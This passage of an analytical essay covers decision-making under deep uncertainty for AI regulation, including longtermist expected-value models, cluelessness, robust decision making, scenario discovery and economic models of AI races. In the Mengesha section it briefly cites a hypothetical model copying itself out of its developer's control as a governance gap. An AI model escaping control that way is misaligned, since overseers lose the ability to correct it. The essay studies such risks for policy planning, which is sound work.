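Here p is the increase in the probability that civilization survives the next thousand years, v is the value of a year of civilization, r is the rate of nullifying events after those thousand years, and T is 500 million years, roughly the time until the Sun could make Earth uninhabitable. The formula is the same as D/r except for p and the end date.

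Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of healthy life). For research that reduces the risk of extinction, he deliberately sets p low. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

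In the other model, civilization spreads to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. The total of a benefit that grows this way is proportional to 1/r⁴, so making the rate r ten times lower can make the total 10,000 times larger. The table shows the value of the extinction research as a multiple of the value of the public health programmes.

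| Nullifying events per year | Civilization stays on Earth | Civilization spreads to the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |

The research is the better option in the second model if r is below about 0.000135 a year. On Earth, r would have to be below about 0.000000012, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding.

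Nobody knows r or which model is right, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for the research. Suppose there is only a one in a thousand chance that civilization spreads to the stars and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that r is one in a million or lower. That one-in-a-million combination alone makes the research about 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. If there is also a one in a million chance that an interstellar civilization would run vast numbers of simulated minds, the research becomes more than 100 billion times as valuable.

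Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it can depend on tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for a willingness to follow such calculations however small the probabilities are. One reviewer suggested a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the simulated minds, which would remove their contribution. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but acknowledges that such judgements are partly subjective. He concludes that longtermism survives this challenge if we simply maximize expected value, but that people who distrust tiny probabilities still have reason to doubt it.

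A national licensing regime would avoid part of the problem, because it might change the risk by percentage points instead of trillionths. If the catastrophe in the invented example would end civilization permanently, a 3.5% chance of preventing it would be worth about 0.035/r years of civilization, where r is the annual rate of later dangers. That is about 5 years if r is 0.69%, the rate Tarsney derives from Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will not survive the century. If r is one in a million, it is about 35,000 years. The case for licensing could therefore be strong without relying on tiny probabilities, but its strength would still depend on r.

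### A short-lived law with a lasting effect

Tarsney suspects that institutional reforms fade faster than gains in humanity's chance of survival, because later generations can undo a reform or achieve it without our help. He offers no data for this intuition. A law and its effects can also last for different lengths of time. If a licensing law prevented an irreversible catastrophe in 2035, Congress could repeal the law in 2040 without undoing the benefit. A law could also remain in force for a century after it stopped having an effect, if every developer would by then follow the same rules without it.

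Lock-in can make a temporary regime matter for a long time, as in the ensembles with several stable end states. Suppose there is a 90% chance that licensing has ordinary effects, which fade at 10% a year, and a 10% chance that it determines which lasting state the country enters, so that its effects fade at only 0.1% a year. With D = 1, the expected total is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 units, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the less likely case. An analyst who instead divided D by the average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities, would get about 11 units.

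Whether a lasting effect is good or bad can be as uncertain as its size. Tarsney raises the possibility that a civilization persists but drifts between good and bad institutions, so that ensuring its existence has little expected value. Similarly, a licensing agency that lasts for centuries could do harm for most of that time if the largest developers took control of it.

### Delaying a catastrophe and preventing it

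A hazard rate is the chance per year of an event that hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate h is constant, the probability of a catastrophe within T years is 1 − e^(−hT). The 13.5% baseline risk over 33 years corresponds to a rate of about 0.44% a year.

Suppose that licensing removes all the risk for nine years, then lapses and has no further effect. That leaves 24 dangerous years before 2060, so the risk by 2060 is 10%. Licensing has the same effect by that date as before, −3.5 points, but what happens to the effect after 2060 depends on when the danger ends.

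| When the danger ends (invented) | Effect by 2060 | Effect by 2160 | Effect by 2560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −3.5 points | −2.3 points | −0.4 points |
| In 2060, with or without licensing | −3.5 points | −3.5 points | −3.5 points |
| After 33 years of dangerous development, whenever these occur | −3.5 points | 0 | 0 |

If the danger never ends, a catastrophe happens eventually in both worlds, and licensing delays it by nine years on average. If the danger ends in 2060 with or without licensing, perhaps because researchers elsewhere find a reliable way to control AI, licensing prevents some catastrophes for good. In the last row, every country must go through the same 33 years of risky development before AI becomes safe. Licensing only moves those years from 2027–2060 to 2036–2069, so the total risk returns to 13.5%.

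A delay that gave everyone alive nine more years of life would be an enormous benefit, though far smaller than the benefit of a civilization surviving for millennia. An analyst can't tell from the −3.5 points by 2060 which of these a regime would achieve. The analyst should at least repeat the calculation with a later end date and say what would eventually make AI safe.

### Lenman's argument

All of this assumes that we can say something about a regime's distant effects. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we can't, even for everyday acts. His argument goes roughly as follows:

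1. If we judge an act by its consequences, we have to count all of them, however late they come.
2. Even a trivial act has consequences that last as long as history does, because small changes in timing affect which children people conceive.
3. These later consequences matter far more, taken together, than the ones we can foresee.
4. We can't foresee the later consequences.
5. So we have no idea which of two acts has the better consequences.

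*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates this with a priest's story about his predecessor, who said that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

The third premise is the most disputed. G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that effects usually shrink with time, like ripples on a pond. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, replies that the number of people whose identities an act affects probably grows with each generation. Others have argued that unforeseen good and bad effects cancel out. Greaves answers that they cancel only partly, because the sum of many independent effects tends to move away from zero. For example, suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 10 units and 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit. The sum of the later effects has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, so the act's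 total effect is negative in about 46% of cases.

Greaves therefore accepts that we can't tell which act will turn out better, but she denies that this makes expected values useless. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. If we give both stories the same probability, they cancel out, and the difference in expected value depends only on the foreseeable effects.

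Lenman had objected to this kind of reasoning because it relies on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle leads to contradictions if it is applied without restriction. If you know nothing about a book's colour, the probability of red is one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower when you list every colour. Greaves replies that a restricted version must be right, since people rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials, even if nobody has yet stated the restriction precisely. This reply seems convincing for the old lady, where the two stories differ only in which act comes first.

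Averaging over perturbed runs does something similar for accidents in a model that mixes fast. Greaves has to assume the two stories are equally likely, but in the ensemble the balance follows from the model's equations.

### When the reasons don't mirror each other

Greaves thinks a different situation, which she calls complex cluelessness, is a real problem. It arises when there are some reasons to expect one act to have systematically better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children could increase the population, or decrease it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population could strain natural resources or produce more inventions. These arguments rest on different evidence and are not symmetrical, so giving them equal weight would be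 arbitrary.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that this distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Even if the boundary is unclear, the distinction is useful for deciding what an ensemble can contribute. Over many runs, a modeller can average out the accidents that follow from saving one child rather than another. But more runs can't correct errors in the equations and parameters that determine whether saving children raises or lowers the birth rate in the model.

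Greaves also places large government decisions, such as whether to go to war, in this category. She adds that most people live with such uncertainty in their own careers and families without feeling paralysed, so the discomfort may be partly psychological.

### Imprecise probabilities

If the evidence doesn't support a single probability, perhaps a rational person shouldn't have one. Imprecise probabilities represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a precise probability to every outcome. The estimated effect of licensing is then a range, like the earlier −10 to +2 points.

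Mogensen combines this idea with a permissive decision rule called maximality, which requires you to prefer one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every function in the set. He applies it to two charities. One gives out bed nets, and the evaluator GiveWell estimates that every $757 to $3,197 it spends does as much good as saving a young child's life. The other grants wishes to seriously ill children, at about $7,500 per wish. Most people who want to do the most good would choose the nets.

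His argument that they need not do so has four steps:

1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the charities comes from effects in the far future.
2. The evidence about those effects is so ambiguous that a reasonable set of functions includes some that favour the wishes.
3. Under maximality, a person with such a set need not prefer the nets.
4. Maximality is plausible enough that we can't rule it out.

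The second step is easier to accept because so much is at stake in the far future. Nick Bostrom estimates that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If he is right, even a tiny doubt about how the nets affect that risk can reverse the comparison. Mogensen suspects that trying to reduce extinction risk directly would do no better, since there is little evidence that such attempts work. He doesn't claim to have proved that the set must be so wide, and he is still inclined to believe the usual recommendations.

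One reply, which Greaves attributes to a sceptic, is that each person should settle on a precise probability, however hard that is, and then maximize expected value. This method always gives an answer, but two people with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions about licensing without either being irrational.

Adam Elga has shown that imprecise probabilities can also lead to missed gains. Someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if a claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but if your probabilities are spread widely enough, maximality allows you to refuse both. Mogensen acknowledges the problem and thinks that the rival rules have faults at least as serious. A government could make a similar mistake by rejecting a series of safety measures one at a time, even though adopting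 them all was sure to help.

*A note against the maximality rule*, a competition entry on a web forum, applies the rule to a pause in AI development. If the probability that a pause lowers existential risk lies between 0.45 and 0.65, maximality allows someone to support the pause, oppose it or do nothing. The entry objects that a person who thought the odds were exactly even would get the same advice, so the rule ignores the fact that most of the range is above one half. This is a real drawback, although a defender could reply that the values inside a range need not be equally likely. The example also assumes that a successful pause would lower the risk by as much as a failed one would raise it. If success lowered the risk by 10 percentage points and failure raised it by 2, the pause would be worth supporting even at a probability of 0.45, because it would lower the risk by 3.4 points on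 average.

### Slowing down while rivals catch up

If the leading country slows its frontier AI development by two years, some engineers will change jobs, meet different partners and have different children. Any of those children might cause or prevent a disaster in 2090, but so might the children who would be born without the slowdown. Greaves's symmetry argument covers these effects, and an ensemble would average them out.

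The slowdown also gives researchers time to make AI safer and rivals time to catch up. These effects are systematic, and neither is the exact opposite of the other. Continuing at full speed could also help rivals, by giving them more advanced work to copy or steal, but there is no reason to expect this separate mechanism to help them exactly as much.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the risk of a catastrophe by 2060 is 13.5% without the slowdown. With the slowdown, extra safety research lowers the risk to 9% if rivals stay behind, but a closer race raises it to 18% if they catch up. If c is the probability that they catch up, the risk with the slowdown is 9 + 9c percent, so the slowdown reduces the risk only if c is below one half.

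An analyst who sets c to 30% and makes 100,000 runs each way will find an effect of about −1.8 points, give or take 0.3. Setting c to 70% will give +1.8 points with the same margin. The runs average out the accidents in both cases, but the analyst has to justify the value of c separately.

If the evidence is consistent with any c from 30% to 60%, the effect lies between −1.8 and +0.9 points, and maximality permits either choice. Learning that c is at most 45% would settle the choice within this model, since the slowdown would then lower the risk by at least 0.45 points. Research on how far behind the rivals are, and how much they depend on the leader's discoveries, could therefore be useful even if it never narrowed c to a single value. Such evidence is also easier to get than evidence about the state of the world in 2090.

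The analyst would also have to ask how long each effect would last. Published safety methods are hard to lose, and rivals can use them too. A lost lead may be temporary if the leading country still has more chips and researchers, or permanent if a rival reaches a decisive advantage first. If researchers can make progress on safety only by studying the most advanced systems, slowing the development of those systems would also slow safety research, and the dangerous years would arrive two years later with much the same risk.

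## Comparing policies across scenarios without a single average

Suppose a government knows only that rivals have between a 30% and a 60% chance of catching up. In the last example, that range is too wide to tell whether a slowdown would raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe, but the government still has to decide. It could pick a number in the middle and calculate an expected effect, or it could look at how each policy would do in several futures and choose one that does tolerably well in all of them.

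### Worst losses and regrets

The next table compares the losses under three policies in three futures. The numbers are invented and have no particular unit. The losses include both harm from AI and benefits that people miss because of the rules. "Light touch" means voluntary commitments and little else. A "verified slowdown" is an international agreement to develop frontier AI more slowly, with inspectors who check that everyone complies. In the "treaty breakdown" future, the leading countries abandon their agreements on AI and race one another.

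| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress, hard safety problems | Treaty breakdown | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | 1 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Licensing | 3 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| Verified slowdown | 9 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

A cautious official might choose the policy with the smallest worst loss, which is the slowdown. Another might want to avoid choosing a policy that turns out to be much worse than the alternatives. Regret measures this. If L(a, f) is the loss from policy a in future f, then

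regret(a, f) = L(a, f) − min_b L(b, f)

where the second term is the smallest loss that any available policy b would give in the same future. If progress is slow, for example, the slowdown loses 9 and light touch loses 1, so the slowdown has a regret of 8. Licensing isn't the best policy in any of the three futures, but it is never more than 7 units worse than the best one. It therefore has the smallest maximum regret.

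Anyone willing to assign probabilities can still calculate expected losses. With 60% on slow progress, 15% on fast progress and 25% on treaty breakdown, light touch has an expected loss of 4.6 and licensing 4.7. Moving five percentage points from treaty breakdown to fast progress changes these figures to 5.4 and 5.0, so licensing becomes the better choice. The slowdown is much worse in both cases, with an expected loss of about 8.

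Few people could defend 15% against 20%, so it helps to work out where the answer changes. Let p₁ be the probability of slow progress and p₂ the probability of fast progress with hard safety problems. Licensing has a lower expected loss than light touch when

p₂ > (1 + p₁) / 10

With p₁ at 60%, the threshold is 16%. Whatever p₁ is, light touch is better if p₂ is below 10%, and licensing is better if p₂ is above about 18%. The slowdown becomes better than licensing only when p₂ reaches a value between 36% and 46%, depending on how the rest of the probability is divided. An official who is undecided near the first threshold might also consider that choosing licensing over light touch can lose at most 2 units, while choosing light touch over licensing can lose 9.

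### Robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM) extends this kind of comparison to computer models with hundreds or thousands of futures. Researchers at RAND developed it, and Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the next one hundred years*, presented methods of this kind for long-term policy analysis. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, writes that RDM aims for better decisions and makes no attempt at better predictions. An analysis usually goes through these steps:

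1. Officials and others with a stake in the decision list the policies, the uncertain factors, the models that link them to outcomes, and the measures of success. For AI licensing, an uncertain factor might be the share of development that moves abroad, and success might mean keeping the risk by 2060 below 11%.
2. The analyst runs every policy through the same large set of futures. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors.
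3. The analyst uses statistics to find out which conditions separate the futures where a policy fails from those where it succeeds.
4. The group revises the policies to deal with those conditions, adds futures that might defeat the revised versions, and repeats the runs.
5. The analyst shows the trade-offs that remain, such as a policy that fails less often but costs more, and the officials choose.

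*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making (RDM) as running the analysis backward. Analysts start with a proposed policy and ask what people would have to believe to reject it. People can then argue about those beliefs without first agreeing on a probability for everything else. In the usual order, experts agree on a forecast and then look for the policy that suits it best. Anyone who dislikes the policy then has a reason to attack the forecast, and a government that trusts the forecast may adopt a policy that fails when events turn out differently.

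Using many futures makes it possible to find thresholds, the points at which conditions would require a different decision. RAND's *Water Planning For the Uncertain Future* describes a study of the Pecos River in New Mexico, whose team chose five scenarios before testing how the water system would perform. The results were easy to follow, but they made thresholds hard to identify. The loss table has the same weakness, as do collections of a few written scenarios. The table shows that light touch does badly when progress is fast and safety is hard, but a legislator can't work out from three futures how fast progress or how hard safety would have to be for that to happen.

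### Finding the futures in which a policy fails

The third step is called scenario discovery. A "scenario" here is a range of conditions, such as all futures with low rainfall and high demand, and doesn't have to include a story.

The crude licensing model from earlier is small enough to show how this works. Licensing removes a share d of the risk from AI development at home, while a share m of development moves abroad and becomes twice as risky. Suppose an analyst makes 12,000 runs, with d spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 and m from 0 to 0.3. Licensing raises the risk in about 1,435 runs, or 12%. The analyst wants a short description of those failures.

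The usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) explains in detail. PRIM searches for a "box", a set of limits on the uncertain factors. It starts with a box that contains every run and tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the runs, from the top or bottom of each factor's range. It keeps whichever cut leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs, then repeats with the smaller box. In the licensing example, the first slice would be the runs with the lowest m or the highest d, where licensing never backfires. The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one bad cut does little damage.

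The result is a series of smaller and smaller boxes, from which the analyst picks one. An optional second stage, called pasting, enlarges the chosen box again as long as the share of failures inside doesn't fall. Two measures help with the choice:

density = failures in the box / runs in the box

coverage = failures in the box / all failures

Computer scientists call these precision and recall. Here are two possible boxes for the licensing example.

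| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d below 0.3 and m above 0.2 | 1,000 | 922 | 92% | 64% |
| d below 0.4 and m above 0.15 | 3,000 | 1,415 | 47% | 99% |

In the smaller box, licensing almost always backfires, but more than a third of the failures lie outside it. The larger box contains nearly all the failures, but it also contains slightly more successes than failures. A legislator who wants to know when to expect failure might prefer the smaller box, while a regulator who wants to miss as few failures as possible might prefer the larger one.

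A box also has to be simple enough to use. EMA Workbench's software guide, *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, gives an example in which 89 of 882 runs are of interest. The first box that PRIM finds contains 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage 51%. But the box sets limits on six factors at once, which few ministers could keep in mind. The main alternative to PRIM is a decision-tree method called CART. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), CART often achieves better density and coverage, but it can need so many separate regions that nobody can interpret the result.

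With few runs, the box depends partly on chance, and a second set of runs from the same model could produce a noticeably different one. Arzamasov proposes training a machine-learning model on the runs, using it to predict the results of many more, and applying PRIM to the predictions. On average, this needed 75% fewer simulations.

### A water plan in Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale in a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND helped the agency test the plan, beginning in 2007.

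RAND modeled the region's water system and ran the plan through 200 futures up to 2030. The futures differed in climate, how well the agency carried out the plan, and social and economic conditions. The agency counted the plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the futures.

Six factors were uncertain, but high costs came from a combination of three. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan should do reasonably well. The agency could therefore prepare for this combination without first deciding how likely climate change was to cause it.

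The agency then considered taking the same first steps but checking the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and changing the plan if the gap passed a set limit. That alone cut failures to about 30. The version it chose, which also immediately expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years, failed in 25 futures. Adopting every improvement at once would have eliminated almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out.

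Most of the gain came from being ready to change course. The gain also depended on the model's assumption that the agency would notice the gap in time and act on it. The fall from 120 failures to 25 doesn't mean that the chance of failure fell from 60% to 12.5%, because nobody had shown that the 200 futures were equally likely.

### Signposts and late warnings

An adaptive plan specifies what to do now, which signs to watch, called signposts, and what to change if a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger. Planners for the Colorado River tested strategies that added water supplies when reservoirs or recent flows fell below set levels. Across 23,508 futures, doing nothing new led to high regret when the river was dry, and building everything led to high regret when it was wet. The adaptive strategies were more balanced, though some still built too little in the driest futures and too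 much in the wettest.

A government could adapt its AI rules in the same way. Suppose it starts with licensing, monitors whether safety research is keeping up, and switches to a verified slowdown if it isn't. Suppose also that monitoring and preparation add 0.5 units (another invented number) to the loss in every future.

| Adaptive plan | Slow progress | Fast progress, hard safety problems | Treaty breakdown | Worst loss | Largest regret |
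|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning comes in time | 3.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Warning comes too late | 3.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 |

The plan beats all three original policies on both worst loss and largest regret if the warning arrives in time. If it arrives late, the plan is slightly worse than ordinary licensing, because the government has paid for a warning it can't use. With probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% for the three futures, the plan has a lower expected loss than licensing only if the warning has at least a 45% chance of arriving in time.

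False alarms raise that figure. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the signpost goes off when progress is slow, leading the government to impose an unnecessary slowdown with a loss of 9. The warning would then need about a 75% chance of coming in time. A more sensitive trigger makes late warnings rarer but false alarms more common, so the official who sets the trigger has to decide which mistake is worse.

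A warning is in time only if

time until the danger > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

If a government reviews the evidence once a year, takes a year to pass a law and needs two more to recruit inspectors, it could take four years to respond. That may be fast enough for a falling water table, but it would be too slow if AI systems went from failing a safety test to causing serious harm in two years. The government could draft the law and train the inspectors in advance, but it would then pay for them even in futures where nobody needs them.

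Signposts can also stay ambiguous for a long time. In 2015 Bloom modelled a Colorado River planner who began in 2012 with a 25% probability of a severe decline in supply. In one simulated future where the severe decline happens, the planner has ruled out the scenarios without a decline by 2040 but still isn't certain which of the two declining scenarios is under way. River flow is public and easy to measure, whereas AI companies and intelligence agencies have reasons to hide how capable their systems are. A signpost that depends on their disclosures may therefore become visible only when it is already time to act.

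### How the choice of futures affects the answer

Critics can object that analysts who refuse to state probabilities still imply them by choosing which futures to list. This is true of anyone who counts futures or averages over them. If the three futures in the loss table count equally, licensing has the lowest average loss, at 6.3. If the analyst splits slow progress into five variants with the same losses and still weights every future equally, light touch has the lowest average, at 4.1 against 4.4 for licensing.

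Splitting a future doesn't affect the worst loss or the largest regret. Leaving one out is the same as giving it a probability of zero, which can change either measure. For example, without the future in which progress is fast and safety is hard, light touch is the best policy by every rule here.

Scenario discovery has the same weakness as the earlier table of values for d and m, because the share of runs in which licensing backfires depends on the ranges the analyst chose. Letting m go up to 0.5 instead of 0.3 would raise that share from 12% to 44%, and density and coverage would change too. But the 29% threshold for relocation when d is 0.4 would not change, so the boundaries of a failure region are more trustworthy than the number of runs inside it.

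Analysts can also look for futures that would overturn their conclusion. In an early RDM study, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes alone with taxes plus subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 futures. Their conclusion in favour of the combination rested on six of the model's 30 uncertain factors, so they had a search algorithm vary the other 24 to look for a plausible future that contradicted it. The algorithm found none. This kind of search is a good test of a conclusion within a model, but it can't find a danger that the model can't represent.

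The remaining reply is to introduce probabilities openly at the end. Lempert and colleagues give the example of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the US government shares insurers' losses from very large attacks. When Congress was deciding in 2007 whether to renew it, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected renewal to cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that without the law a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims.

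RAND varied this payment from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses, along with 16 other factors. The two that mattered most were the share Congress would pay and the probability of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. The law saved taxpayers money over a wide range of both, and assuming almost any payment above zero would have reversed the agencies' conclusion. Readers could therefore judge that conclusion by deciding whether they believed Congress would pay nothing, without having to accept RAND's view of Congress.

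This resembles the problem of choosing a baseline for AI licensing, because the cost of having no law depended on what politicians would do after a disaster. Congress renewed the law, and RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though that is its own assessment of its work.

### Extra options and extreme cases

Adding a policy that nobody would choose can change which of the others has the smallest maximum regret, though it can't change how the others rank by worst loss or expected loss. Suppose someone adds a total ban on frontier AI to the loss table, with losses of 20, 1 and 15. The ban does slightly better than the slowdown when progress is fast and safety is hard, and much worse otherwise. Its largest regret is 19, so it wouldn't be chosen. But it lowers the best achievable loss in the fast-progress scenario from 4 to 1, which raises licensing's largest regret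 from 7 to 10. The slowdown's largest regret is still 8, so it becomes the preferred policy.

This gives lobbyists a way to influence the result by proposing options they don't want. A defender of regret could answer that the change makes sense if the ban is a real possibility, because a government that chooses licensing then gives up more in the fast future than it seemed to. This answer is convincing only for policies the government could adopt, so the analyst should justify the list of options as carefully as the list of futures. It also helps to compare licensing directly with the slowdown in each future, since those differences don't depend on the other options.

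Extreme futures are a problem for both rules. Suppose we add a future in which a hostile state builds uncontrollable AI whatever anyone else does, with losses of 40 for light touch, 41 for licensing and 42 for the slowdown. Light touch now has the smallest worst loss, but only by one unit, in a future where the choice of policy hardly matters. The largest regrets stay at 16, 7 and 8, so licensing still has the smallest. Regret handles this case better because it excludes harm that no available policy would prevent.

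Minimax regret works badly when the choice of policy matters a lot in one extreme future. If only a slowdown prevents some disaster, and the losses are 100 under light touch, 100 under licensing and 10 under the slowdown, then the largest regret is 90 for both light touch and licensing. The slowdown ranks first even if the disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening. RDM analysts often avoid this problem by looking for policies with low regret over a wide range of futures instead of strictly minimizing the largest regret. They can also leave out futures they consider implausible.

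Leaving out extreme futures is risky when comparing AI policies, because preventing rare disasters is a large part of the case for regulation. It would be better to report the results with and without the disaster, along with the disaster probability at which the preferred policy changes. If the other three futures split the remaining probability 60/20/20, the slowdown has a lower expected loss than licensing once the disaster's probability exceeds about 3.2%. Readers can then see which of the two policies has the lower expected loss under their own estimate, whether that is one in a billion or 10%.

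### Proposals for AI governance

A 2026 project proposal recommends using these methods to plan AI governance. Its author found many forecasts and illustrative scenarios about AI, but no one using computers to explore thousands of futures and look for where policies fail. The proposal calls for a shared, open-source model that think tanks could adapt to test their own plans. A consultancy might adapt it for them.

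The proposal is most persuasive when it shows how many things could interact. China might blockade Taiwan to stop chip exports, or invade and try to seize the factories. The factories might survive, or their owners might destroy them. The United States might have stockpiled chips beforehand, or not. These and similar possibilities produce more combinations than a workshop could discuss, and the best policy in one might be a mistake in another. Adaptive planning would let a think tank prepare responses to some of these combinations and watch for signs that it will need to use them.

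The proposal has not yet produced a working model or any results, so it shows only that someone thinks the method would help. It also acknowledges a serious drawback. If many think tanks adapt one base model, they will tend to miss the same dangers, whereas organisations that plan separately might at least make different mistakes. Building several small models independently, with different assumptions about politics, would probably be a better use of the money than making one model very detailed.

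Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, uses ideas from RDM to criticise the safety policies that AI developers write for themselves. These policies already have something like signposts, since a model that shows a dangerous ability in testing triggers stricter safeguards. But the triggers are internal to each company, and each deals with one type of hazard. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself. The policies have no clear trigger for this and no agreed plan for how cloud providers, governments and other developers should respond.

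The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with the triggers that would make them act and the actions they would take. The authority would check these plans for gaps and conflicts. A bond might be used to discourage empty promises, and an organisation would lose its bond if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

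Part of the argument rests on experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapses when they don't know where the threshold for disaster lies, and Mengesha thinks AI developers face the same danger. The registry would only partly address this, because companies would learn how others planned to respond but still wouldn't know how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes dangerous. Mengesha also recognises that triggers can be wrong in either direction, that companies might file plans they can't carry out, and that a company or agency might gain control of the scenario library and narrow or widen it to suit itself.

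The paper doesn't test any policy across simulated futures. A registry could make this easier, because a model of AI governance needs rules for how each company and government reacts to an incident, and analysts currently have to guess most of those rules. Plans filed in the registry would give them a starting point, which they could check against what the organisations did in drills and real incidents.

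## Formal models of AI regulation and what they compare

Economists who model AI regulation usually assume what each company wants, rather than asking about its plans, and work out what it would do under different rules. The result is typically an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one could do better by changing only their own. The baseline in these models may be an unregulated market, a race with fewer companies or a later launch date, none of which is quite the same as "no licensing".

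### Rules for only one company in the chain

For many AI products, a developer builds a general model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer brings the product to level b₀, the specialist raises it to b₁, and they share a revenue that grows with b₁. If the developer's share is s, and we scale prices and costs to 1, the profits are

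developer: s·b₁ − b₀²

specialist: (1 − s)·b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, bringing it to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist to reach 0.49 but requires nothing of the developer. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will do all the work rather than lose the product. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005.

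Safety can fall further than in that example. When the two companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum lowers safety.

The result depends on what companies do without regulation. In the model, they invest in safety because customers pay for it, and a rule can backfire only if it demands less safety than they would have achieved without it. If neither company would have invested, there would be no voluntary investment for a weak rule to displace. The model therefore seems better suited to the reliability of a medical chatbot, which hospitals will pay for, than to the prevention of a catastrophe whose victims are mostly not customers.

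Stronger rules have the opposite effect. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third, to 0.25. A private agreement couldn't achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by breaking it. A minimum of 1 for the specialist alone also doubles safety, but the developer then does just enough to keep the specialist in business, and the specialist makes no profit.

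A larger numerical example models performance as well as safety and has three specialists in different fields. Setting a minimum for the specialists alone makes the product less safe in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum for the developer removes this effect.

Licensing frontier developers avoids this problem because it regulates the first company in the chain, but the patchwork of state laws might not. If most states set weak standards for businesses that use AI and left developers unregulated, the patchwork could be more dangerous than continued voluntary commitments, although the invented example puts the risk at 13% under the patchwork and 15% under voluntary commitments.

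### More competitors in the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that compete to reach AGI first. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Shifting resources from speed to safety lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe once it arrives, but it also delays that arrival and reduces the company's chance of winning.

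The model compares races that have the same total resources but different numbers of companies. Dividing the resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

A company can prefer to win an AI race even when winning has a negative expected value, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose being first is worth 10 to a company if all goes well, a catastrophe is worth −50 to every company, and the chance of a catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, but letting a rival win is worth −0.3 × 50 = −15, so the company would still rather win. Dziuda similarly argues in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe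 affects companies whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate".

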